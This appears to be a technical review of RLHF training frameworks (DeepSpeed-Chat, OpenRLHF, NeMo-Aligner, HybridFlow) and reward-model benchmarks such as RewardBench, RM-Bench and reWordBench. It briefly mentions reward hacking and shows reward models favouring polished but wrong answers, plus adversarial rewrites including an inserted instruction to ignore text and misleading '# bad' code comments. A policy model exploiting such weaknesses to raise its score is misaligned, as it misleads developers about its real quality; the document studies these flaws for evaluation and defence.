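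Generation is slow even though it involves relatively little arithmetic, about 20% of the computation in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, which used prompts and responses of 256 tokens each. The policy generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of 16-bit weights. At 2 terabytes per second, roughly the memory speed of an 80 GB A100, each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 1,000-token response at least 7 seconds. The GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. In training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens each time it reads the weights.

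Generating many responses at once is more efficient because they share each read of the weights, but each response needs its own *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and takes up a lot of memory. Generation therefore tends to work best with the model split across only a few GPUs and several copies running in parallel. Training needs 16 bytes per parameter instead of 2, so the model has to be split across more GPUs.

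Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, measured how much generation slows when it uses the same layout as training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 GPUs, with each copy split across eight. Splitting each copy across two GPUs during generation cut generation time by 60.3%. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, splitting across four worked best and cut generation time by 36.4%. Using fewer GPUs per copy gave no further gain because each GPU then had to hold more of the cache.

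### DeepSpeed-Chat: one engine with two modes

DeepSpeed-Chat keeps the policy on one set of GPUs and changes its layout between generation and training. For training it uses ZeRO, Rajbhandari and colleagues' memory-saving method. In ZeRO's most thorough form, ZeRO-3, each GPU stores only a fraction of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. Each GPU fetches the rest of a layer's weights from the others just before using them and drops them afterwards.

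Fetching weights this way is practical when one pass covers whole responses, but generation would have to repeat it for every token. DeepSpeed-Chat's Hybrid Engine therefore switches to *tensor parallelism* for generation when the policy is too large for one GPU. Each GPU keeps a fixed slice of every layer, and the GPUs exchange only their results, which are much smaller than the weights.

On a machine with eight GPUs, Yao and colleagues measured 6 to 19 times the throughput of Colossal-AI, another open framework, and 1.4 to 10.5 times that of a Hugging Face setup. They reported that one pass of PPO over about 132,000 prompts took nine hours and cost about $290 for a 13-billion-parameter policy on eight 80 GB A100s. A 175-billion-parameter policy took 20 hours on 64 GPUs.

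The reward model in these runs had 350 million parameters. The value model was presumably the same size, since it usually starts from the reward model. By the 16-byte rule from the earlier memory table, training a 13-billion-parameter policy with reward and value models this small takes about 240 GB, compared with 468 GB if all four models had 13 billion parameters. The published times are therefore a poor guide to how long training takes with a full-size reward model. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a larger reward model would let the policy improve further before its quality declined.

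### The parts of OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF is built mainly from existing tools. Ray, a library for running Python programs across many machines, starts each model's processes on the GPUs the user assigns and moves data between them. vLLM, an engine for running language models quickly, generates the responses. DeepSpeed trains the policy and the value model with ZeRO-3.

Two features of vLLM matter most here. It allocates cache memory in small blocks as a response grows, which Hu and colleagues say cuts waste to under 4%. It also starts a new response as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the longest one in the batch.

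OpenRLHF uses ordinary Hugging Face Transformers models. A post from vLLM (2025) describes this as an advantage over heavier frameworks such as Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training very large models. The same post credits OpenRLHF's architecture with influencing verl, which also uses Ray and vLLM.

This design's drawback is that it needs two copies of the policy, one for training and one for generation. After each round of training, OpenRLHF has to send the new weights to vLLM, or the old policy would generate the next batch. It usually does this through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, each transfer moves 140 GB. Sheng and colleagues say the transfer can take up to 36.4% of a step's time when training and generation run on different GPUs.

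Hu and colleagues count 8,523 lines of core code in OpenRLHF, compared with 19,071 in TRL and 32,325 in verl. They offer this as evidence that OpenRLHF is easy to use and modify. DeepSpeed-Chat has only 2,378 lines, though, and much of the complexity in OpenRLHF is in Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed. They acknowledge that updates to those projects can cause compatibility problems.

### Training the reward model

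Reward-model training involves only one model and no generation, so OpenRLHF runs it with DeepSpeed alone. The README's example starts from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which the PPO example also uses as its policy. It makes one pass over the preference pairs, in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.000009. TRL defaults to three passes and a learning rate about eleven times as high. The example also allows texts of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times TRL's default limit.

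Several settings save memory or computation. Each GPU processes one pair at a time and accumulates gradients until the batch is complete. *Sample packing* joins several texts into one long sequence, so the GPU spends less time on padding. The example also uses *gradient checkpointing*, which recomputes activations instead of storing them.

OpenRLHF recommends naming the output layer `score`, which is the name Transformers uses. Other software can then load the reward model as a standard classifier with one output. The README's loading example pads texts on the left and reads the score at the last position. With padding on the right, the same code would read an invalid score from a padding token for every text shorter than the longest in its batch.

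### One batch through the PPO command

OpenRLHF's PPO example trains the Llama 3 8B policy on eight GPUs with a ready-made 8-billion-parameter reward model. Prompts and responses can each be up to 1,024 tokens long. In the command's settings, "actor" means the policy and "critic" means the value model.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `--rollout.batch_size` | 1,024 | Prompts in each batch |
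| `--rollout.n_samples_per_prompt` | 1 | Responses to each prompt |
| `--vllm.num_engines` | 4 | Copies of the policy used for generation |
| `--vllm.tensor_parallel_size` | 2 | GPUs for each of those copies |
| `--vllm.gpu_memory_utilization` | 0.5 | Share of GPU memory that vLLM may use |
| `--train.batch_size` | 128 | Responses in each update |
| `--train.max_epochs` | 1 | Training passes over each batch |
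| `--actor.adam.lr` | 0.0000005 | Policy's learning rate |
| `--critic.adam.lr` | 0.000009 | Value model's learning rate |
| `--algo.kl.init_coef` | 0.01 | Strength of the KL penalty (β) |
| `--train.colocate_all` | On | Whether all models and vLLM share the same GPUs |

A batch starts with 1,024 prompts, or about 256 for each vLLM copy of the policy. Once the responses are finished, the other three models process them, and the training copy of the policy calculates the probability of each token. These passes cover at most about 2.1 million tokens and can process the tokens in each response in parallel.

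OpenRLHF then computes the advantages, splits the batch into eight groups of 128 responses, and updates the policy once on each group. PPO uses each response only once, but the policy has already changed by the second group, so the clip can take effect from then on. After the eighth update, OpenRLHF sends the new weights to vLLM and the next batch begins. The example uses at most 100,000 prompts, which makes about 98 batches and 780 updates.

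The value model has 18 times the policy's learning rate, so it can adapt to new responses while the policy changes slowly. The KL coefficient of 0.01 is a fifth of TRL's default, so the penalty for the same drift is a fifth as large. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, and the command turns on an option that normalises the reward model's scores. With a coefficient of 0, OpenRLHF doesn't need a reference model.

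Instead of loading a reward model with this command, users can point OpenRLHF to one on another server or to their own Python function. The function receives text instead of token IDs, so it can call a reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's. TRL's current PPO trainer requires both models to use the same tokenizer.

By the 16-byte rule, the four 8-billion-parameter models need 288 GB, or 36 GB per GPU if spread evenly across eight GPUs. On GPUs with 80 GB, vLLM takes another 40 GB, leaving only 4 GB per GPU for activations and everything else. The example therefore turns on a sleep mode for both vLLM and DeepSpeed, so that each frees GPU memory while the other is working. Without sharing, giving eight GPUs to each of the four models and eight to vLLM would take 40 GPUs.

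### How NeMo-Aligner and HybridFlow divide the work

NeMo-Aligner (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the loop into two jobs, which can run on different clusters. The policy and the reference model share one job because they have the same architecture. The reference model's weights stay in CPU memory and replace the policy's on the GPUs when needed. The value model and the reward model share the second job in the same way. The first job sends finished responses to the second and keeps working while it waits for scores and value predictions.

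NeMo-Aligner generates responses with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, which compiles the policy once at the start. After each training step, NeMo-Aligner replaces the weights in the compiled version. Shen and colleagues timed PPO with a 70-billion-parameter policy and a value model of the same size on 96 H100 GPUs. A step with 128 responses took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 for generation, 8.5 for training and 3.1 for replacing the weights. The job running the policy waited only 0.01 seconds for the job running the value model.

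Shen and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. A step took 372.2 seconds without TensorRT-LLM, 207.6 without a separate layout for generation, 169.0 without in-place weight replacement, and 82.8 when the first job had to wait for each reply. Since everything else in the setup stayed the same, this is strong evidence that a dedicated generation engine is valuable. They also checked that the training worked, and found that PPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 7.96 to 8.13.

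HybridFlow focuses on how to control the GPUs. In the frameworks Sheng and colleagues compared it with, every GPU runs its own program, and the programs coordinate by sending messages. If the policy's program sends responses, the value model's program must be written to receive them at exactly that point. Changing the algorithm therefore means changing several programs. A single central program would be easier to change, but it would be slow if it had to direct every operation on every GPU.

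HybridFlow combines the two approaches. A central program calls large operations such as "generate responses" or "compute values", and the GPUs assigned to each model coordinate to carry them out. The main PPO loop takes eight lines of code. Safe-RLHF, a method that adds a second scoring model for safety, takes five more. For ReMax, which has no value model, the user deletes the value model's lines and adds a second generation call. OpenRLHF also adopted a single controller in April 2025.

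HybridFlow's other main feature is that it uses less memory and moves less data when switching between training and generation. Suppose training splits the policy into quarters across four GPUs, and generation uses two copies, each split into halves. In the usual arrangement, GPUs 1 and 2 hold the first copy and GPUs 3 and 4 hold the second. GPU 2 trains the second quarter but needs the third and fourth for generation, so it has to store all three. HybridFlow instead puts the first half on both GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half on both GPUs 3 and 4. Each GPU already has half of what it needs and fetches only one more quarter.

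For a 7-billion-parameter policy with two such groups (eight GPUs in all), Sheng and colleagues' formulas give 3.5 GB of incoming weights per GPU with HybridFlow and 12.25 GB with DeepSpeed-Chat. Peak memory for the weights is 7 GB with HybridFlow and 14 GB with DeepSpeed-Chat. In their tests, HybridFlow shortened the switch by 11.7 seconds on average, and by up to 78.2 seconds with 70-billion-parameter models.

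### Separate or shared GPUs

When each model has its own GPUs, several models can run at the same time and none has to be moved out of memory. But each stage of the training loop uses only some of the models, so the GPUs holding the others sit idle. While the policy generates, for example, the GPUs for the reward, reference and value models are unused. When all the models share every GPU, no GPU has to wait for a model on another one, but the models have to run one at a time.

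Sheng and colleagues tested several placements within HybridFlow, so differences between frameworks couldn't affect the result. They ran PPO with four models of equal size and kept the batch at 1,024 prompts.

| GPUs | Fastest placement |
|---|---|
| 16 to 64 | All models share all GPUs |
| 96 to 128, 34-billion-parameter models | Policy and reference model on one half, value and reward models on the other |
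| 96, 13-billion-parameter models | The same two halves |
| 128, 13-billion-parameter models | Each model on its own GPUs |

With a fixed batch size, each GPU has less to compute as the cluster grows and spends more of its time on communication. Beyond some cluster size, running different models in parallel on smaller groups of GPUs is faster. That size would be different with larger batches or longer responses.

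The best placement can change when the models differ in size. With a 13-billion-parameter policy and 70-billion-parameter value and reward models, sharing GPUs was 44.8% faster on average than the other placements on up to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, the fastest placement put the value model on 64 GPUs and the other three models on the remaining 64.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues argued for giving each model its own GPUs, but OpenRLHF's current README recommends sharing GPUs to run the full loop on limited hardware, as these results would suggest for small clusters. The "separate" placement in HybridFlow's test differed slightly from OpenRLHF's original one. It used the same 64 GPUs for the policy's training and generation, while OpenRLHF gave vLLM its own GPUs and so left more of them idle at each stage.

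### Which framework is fastest?

The OpenRLHF and HybridFlow papers each report that their own framework is faster than its rivals.

| Measured by | Comparison | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat | PPO, 1,024 prompts | 236.8 and 855.09 seconds (3.6 times faster) |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and verl 0.4.0 | DAPO, 14 billion parameters, responses up to 8K tokens, 8 H200 GPUs | 328.6 and 511.1 seconds per step (1.56 times faster) |
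| Hu and colleagues | OpenRLHF and TRL | GRPO on GSM8K | 1,657 and 5,189 seconds (3.1 times faster) |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow and OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | PPO, 7 to 70 billion parameters, up to 128 A100 GPUs | 3.25 times faster on average, 5.93 at most |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow and DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | Same | 3.67 times faster on average, 7.84 at most |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow and NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | Same | 12.52 times faster on average, 20.57 at most |

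The comparison with DeepSpeed-Chat in the 2025 OpenRLHF paper looks unreliable. Hu and colleagues say that the hardware and settings were identical but don't specify the model size or the GPUs. They give DeepSpeed-Chat's time as 855.09 seconds, the same figure that the 2024 version reports for a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 A800 GPUs. OpenRLHF took 471.11 seconds in that earlier test, 1.8 times faster. A new run is unlikely to match the old one to the hundredth of a second, so the 2025 paper probably compares a new OpenRLHF time with an old DeepSpeed-Chat time. Part of the increase in OpenRLHF's speedup from 1.8 to 3.6 times could then come from newer hardware or a newer version of vLLM.

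The comparison with verl is better documented, but its averages are wrong. Hu and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.68 for the 14-billion-parameter model, although the highest of the four speedups behind it is 1.56. They describe the averages as geometric means, but recalculating them from the published times gives 1.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (reported as 1.22), 1.18 for the 7-billion one (reported as 1.42), and 1.39 for the 14-billion one. OpenRLHF was still faster in all twelve tests, though sometimes only slightly. For example, with the 7-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 8K tokens, a step took 226.4 seconds with OpenRLHF and 232.4 with verl.

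Hu and colleagues attribute the speedup partly to DAPO, a relative of GRPO, but both frameworks used it in the test. DAPO also needs no value model, and the rewards came from checking answers rather than from a reward model, so the result doesn't show which framework runs the four-model PPO loop faster, though it is relevant to people training models to reason. The test against TRL used GRPO rather than PPO, on a set of school maths problems, and the paper doesn't give the model size, the GPUs or TRL's version.

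HybridFlow's tests cover the four-model loop, but they use an earlier version of OpenRLHF than the one in Hu and colleagues' verl comparison. The gap also depended on cluster size. With 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, HybridFlow was only 1.68 times as fast as OpenRLHF in PPO. Its very large lead over NeMo-Aligner probably reflects the version tested. Sheng and colleagues attribute NeMo-Aligner's slow generation to the lack of a key-value cache, while Shen and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM alone made their steps almost seven times faster.

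A fair test would use current versions of each framework with the same models, algorithm, GPUs and numerical precision. Experts in each framework would tune it within the same memory limits. The test would also have to control for response length, because a policy that writes shorter answers finishes each step sooner. Sheng and colleagues did this by making every response 1,024 tokens long. But that removes the variation in length that vLLM's scheduling can exploit, so a second test with natural lengths, measured in tokens per second, would be useful.

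A fair speed comparison also requires the frameworks to produce equally good policies. Neither paper reports the quality of the policies from its speed tests, so the fastest framework in those tests could need more training steps to reach the same result. A comparison could account for both speed and quality by measuring how long each framework takes to reach a given score on a separate test. The reward model's score wouldn't be enough, since a policy can raise it through reward hacking.

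## 2024: RewardBench and the tests that showed what it missed

In March 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a common test for reward models. It includes about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, software for running reward models on them, and a public leaderboard. Until then, developers had mostly tested on older preference data, and newer training sets such as UltraFeedback came with no test data.

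Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of responses in which one was worse for a reason anyone could check, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. A good reward model should get every such pair right, so the gap between its score and 100% would mostly reflect its own mistakes, not disagreement between labellers.

### What the test contains

Most of the pairs come from existing tests of language models.

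| Category | Pairs | Sources | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT Bench (68) | The clearly better answer to an open-ended request |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT Bench (37) | The answer that does what the prompt asked |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), a set of refusals from the Allen Institute (200), Do-Not-Answer (136) | A refusal if the request is harmful, an answer if it only sounds harmful |
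| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984), PRM800K (447) | Correct code or a correct mathematical solution |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Test data from four older preference datasets | The response that people preferred |

The Chat pairs are easy by design. One group compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another compares responses rated 10 with responses rated 1. Chat Hard uses responses with similar ratings, plus pairs from LLMBar, many of which were written to fool language models acting as judges. In the largest LLMBar group, the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt and may be very well written.

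In the Safety category, the correct choice is a refusal in 490 pairs and an answer in the other 250, whose prompts are harmless but contain an alarming word. A model that always preferred refusals would therefore score 66%. Each coding pair contains a correct program and a buggy copy, which often differ by only one or two tokens, and the pairs cover six languages. Each maths pair contains a correct solution written by a human and a wrong one written by a language model.

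Lambert and colleagues assembled the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand, collecting human preferences for only a few groups. They designed the benchmark so that chosen responses were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, because earlier research had found that reward models tend to favour long text.

### From one prompt to the final score

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of a test item. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response, "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins," is longer and true, but it names three animals.

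RewardBench's software pairs the prompt with each response, and the reward model scores each pair separately. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 1.9, the model fails the item. Failing one of the 456 items in Chat Hard lowers the model's score by 0.22 points in that category and about 0.05 points overall.

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, maths and code each make up half the score, so one maths pair counts as much as 2.2 coding pairs. Prior Sets is a plain average over its four datasets, and Lambert and colleagues give it half weight because the data is noisy and the tasks are poorly defined. The final score is

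$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

These choices matter when models have similar scores. One Chat pair changes the final score as much as five or six coding pairs. Some later papers also leave out Prior Sets, which raises almost every model's score. ArmoRM, the best model in the June 2024 version of the *RewardBench* paper, scores 89.0 with Prior Sets and 90.8 without them.

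The software can run ordinary reward models with a scoring head, models with unusual architectures, language models that compare two responses in writing, and models trained with DPO. Running one model takes about 12 hours on an A100 GPU. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models and published the score each one gave to every response, so others can study how far apart the scores are as well as which response scored higher. They found that few reward models' scores were centred on zero or followed a bell curve, and noted that nobody yet knew which distribution was best for reinforcement learning.

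### Scoring a model trained with DPO

When RewardBench appeared, the public had access to more DPO models than classifiers. A DPO model has no scoring head, but Rafailov and colleagues had shown that its probabilities imply a reward. They took their formula for the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

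$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses answer the same one. The coefficient β doesn't affect the order either. RewardBench therefore counts a DPO model as correct if

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} > \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

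The model passes if DPO training raised the chosen response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's.

The reference model is needed because a response's raw probability depends heavily on things other than quality. Each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long responses nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones. Suppose a good 40-token response has a log probability of −60 under the trained model and −66 under the reference model, while a bad 10-token response has −15 and −14. The log ratios are +6 and −1, so the good response scores higher. Without the reference model, the scores would be −60 and −15, and the bad response would score higher.

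Lambert and colleagues measured this on 14 DPO models. Leaving out the reference model lowered the average over the four main categories by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, for example, fell from 82.2 to 64.2. For ten of the models, the largest drop was in Safety.

Reasoning scores hardly fell, and one model's rose by 13.7 points. This is probably because the coding pairs are nearly identical. Length makes little difference in such pairs, and a reference model that already assigns a higher probability to correct code than to buggy code will cancel some of the trained model's preference for the correct code.

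Three Qwen chat models were another exception, gaining between 25 and 36 points in Chat when scored without a reference model. With one, they had scored only 54 to 62, not far above chance. Qwen's developers hadn't documented which reference model they used in training, and Lambert and colleagues found that a similar but wrong reference model could lower a DPO model's score to about chance. A mismatched reference model might therefore explain Qwen's low Chat scores, in which case those scores are weak evidence about the models themselves.

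### The first results

| Type | Best model of that type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Average of the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom classifier | ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| Generative model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | – | 88.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | FsfairX Llama 3 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
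| DPO model | StableLM 2 12B Chat | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 81.0 |

ArmoRM is a classifier that scores several qualities separately and uses a second, small network to weight them according to the prompt. Its lead over Gemini is larger than the gap between their published totals, 89.0 and 88.1, because Gemini's total doesn't include a Prior Sets score, which would have lowered it. Gemini scored higher on Chat Hard. Llama 3 70B Instruct was the best generative model with public weights, but its score of 75.4 was far below those of classifiers a ninth of its size.

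DPO models scored respectably in the four new categories but close to chance on the older preference data. Some classifiers had an advantage on the older data because they had trained on the matching training sets, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4. Huang and colleagues had also found DPO less accurate than an ordinary reward model on held-out human preferences, so the weakness looks real.

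Chat Hard was the most useful category for telling the models apart. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91.9% of its MT Bench pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of the LLMBar pairs whose rejected response answers a similar but different prompt. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have rewarded something in the rejected responses, most likely how good they looked.

Reward models with low average Safety scores failed in different ways. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, but scored the answer higher for 94.8% of harmless ones. Qwen1.5 14B Chat was right on 93.0% of the dangerous requests and only 41.6% of the harmless ones. A developer could use such results to predict what kind of mistake a policy might learn from a reward model.

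Scores rose with size among Tülu 2 DPO models, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. They did not rise consistently among Qwen1.5 chat models, which scored 68.7 at 7 billion parameters, 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion.

### How quickly the scores rose

By October 2024 a new model was in first place. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter classifier that averaged 93.8 over the four main categories, three points above ArmoRM. Most of the gain was in Chat Hard, which rose from 76.8 to 91.4. A retrained version reached 94.3, and an unreleased version scored 96.8 out of 100.

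Differences between leading models had also become hard to interpret. Treating the test pairs as a random sample gives a score near 94 a standard error of about half a point, so two models half a point apart could easily swap ranks on a new set of similar pairs.

The Skywork team did this with surprisingly little data, cutting 378,000 public preference pairs to about 82,000. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on the smaller set scored 92.5, while the same base model trained on a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs scored 86.9. Careful selection clearly improved the score, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously.

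ArmoRM had chosen the preferred response in about 73% of the final pairs, so the new leader was trained largely on the old leader's preferences. The team also used RewardBench to compare eight loss functions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, against 93.7 for a version with an adjusted temperature and 87.6 for the worst alternative. When developers use test scores to choose between methods, the test becomes partly a development set, even if none of its items enter the training data.

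Liu, Zeng and colleagues held back their highest-scoring models, partly because the models needed more testing in RLHF. They said it was unclear whether such high scores came from overfitting or from better reward signals.

### Test prompts in the training data

While the Skywork researchers were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and having it generate both the user's question and the answer. The RewardBench team suspected that the model had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them.

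The RewardBench team supplied a script that looks for matching runs of 7 to 13 words.

| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed about 5,000 pairs, leaving 77,000, and retrained both models. The scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one, whereas they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

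One likely reason is that the training pairs shared only their prompts with RewardBench, so memorising their responses wouldn't help a reward model pick the response RewardBench labels as better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's, though they didn't check this pair by pair.

The experiment doesn't settle how much the overlap mattered. The gains are about the size of the standard error, and the retrained models also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which could have helped on its own. Results also varied by category, with the larger model losing 1.5 points in Chat Hard and gaining 2.0 in Reasoning. The counts do establish that the problem was widespread, since the mixture of 700,000 pairs that other developers were using had nearly three times as many matching prompts.

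### RM-Bench: small errors and attractive formatting

Many RewardBench pairs consist of a strong model's response and a weak model's. A reward model can rank these correctly by favouring the strong model's style, without assessing whether the answer is correct. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that shortcut by having GPT-4o write both responses.

For chat, the researchers used a prompt with many examples to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For maths and code, they sampled many answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rejected response is a refusal GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overly cautious. The researchers departed from the design for the 284 harmful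 prompts, using an uncensored Llama model because GPT-4o wouldn't readily write harmful answers. There are 1,327 items in total.

They then rewrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the chosen responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens, respectively. Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine comparisons per prompt.

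| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Normal* accuracy covers pairs in which both answers have the same style. In the *hard* setting the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in the *easy* setting the right answer does.

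In one example from the paper, the reward model URM Llama 3 8B gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong and lowers its score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66. The model therefore passes the normal comparison by 0.01 and fails the hard one by 0.18. At β = 0.05, the formula for the ideal PPO policy turns those gaps into factors of about 1.2 in favour of the correct sentence and 37 in favour of the longer wrong one.

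The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model scored 92.5 on RewardBench and had the highest average here, but did slightly worse than chance in the hard setting. Its accuracy in that setting was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Its accuracy in the normal setting shows that it can often tell the right answer from the wrong one, but style affects its scores more than correctness does when the two conflict.

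The average can hide this completely. BTRM and SOLAR are 0.1 points apart overall but 35 points apart in the hard setting, because a preference for elaborate answers helps on easy comparisons about as often as it hurts on hard ones. Those errors won't cancel out in training, where the policy can write every answer in the style that scores best.

Results from the hard setting need some caution, because the concise versions are GPT-4o's summaries of longer responses and some of them will have lost useful content. A person might reasonably prefer a 400-token response with one small mistake to a correct 40-token answer. Summarising could also remove the error that made a response wrong. These objections are stronger for chat than for maths, where the concise answers still average about 320 tokens and extra detail hardly makes up for a wrong final answer.

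Scoring correctness separately from style didn't solve the problem either. The Nemotron reward model gives a response several scores, including one for correctness and one for verbosity. Its correctness scores for right and wrong responses were clearly separated in safety but overlapped heavily in maths and code.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared DPO models with classifiers trained on the same four preference datasets. In every comparison, the DPO models were more accurate by 2.0 to 5.3 points with their reference model, but less accurate without it. Huang and colleagues found the opposite result on summaries, but they used held-out preferences similar to the training data, while RM-Bench consists of deliberately constructed errors that neither kind of model had trained on. All the RM-Bench comparisons used one family of 13-billion-parameter models, so it is too early to call this a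 general advantage for DPO.

### reWordBench: the same pairs in other words

Adding a space before each full stop should not change how a reward model ranks two responses. Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, built reWordBench by applying 28 such changes to RewardBench items, then measured how much accuracy fell. Where possible, they changed both responses in the same way so that any loss of style would affect them equally.

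Some changes use fixed templates. The question about ocean animals might be given ten quotation marks on each side, or be preceded by a sentence and an instruction to ignore it. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, and text converted to speech and back. The rest target particular subjects. In Python, for instance, the researchers shortened the variable names, or added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the buggy one.

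The tests covered seven classifiers and three generative models from near the top of the leaderboard in December 2024. All of them lost accuracy, often falling below chance on the more adversarial changes. The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the changes affected the ranking as well as the scores. The larger Skywork model trained on the cleaned data reversed its preference after a paraphrase, so removing overlapping prompts hadn't made it robust.

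The most damaging discovery was a formatting flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. In every pair, the correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one has it under a Markdown heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A program that looked only for the box would have scored 100% on the original maths pairs, which make up half of Reasoning and a ninth of the final score.

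The reward models also weren't relying on the box alone, or they would have fallen to zero instead of 73%. Some of the other changes are unfair tests of judgment. A "# bad" comment gives some information, even if it is false, and a paraphrase can change what an answer says. Harmless-looking changes, such as different spacing, are better evidence, because no sensible reader would reverse a preference over them.

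Wu and colleagues then tried to train a steadier reward model. They used data in which each response has a target score $s$, had Llama 3 paraphrase each response $y$ into $\tilde{y}$, and minimised

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with α = 10. The second term penalises giving a response and its paraphrase different scores.

| Category | Standard model: original → changed | Steadier model: original → changed |
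|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases also helped with typing errors, misleading comments and other changes the model had never seen. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the same target scores, helped less. The exception is Safety, where the steadier model lost less accuracy but still ended up less accurate, perhaps because the training data had no examples of refusals.

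When Wu and colleagues used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling and for training, a Llama 3 judge preferred the results from the steadier model, even though the standard model scores higher in all four RewardBench categories on the original items.

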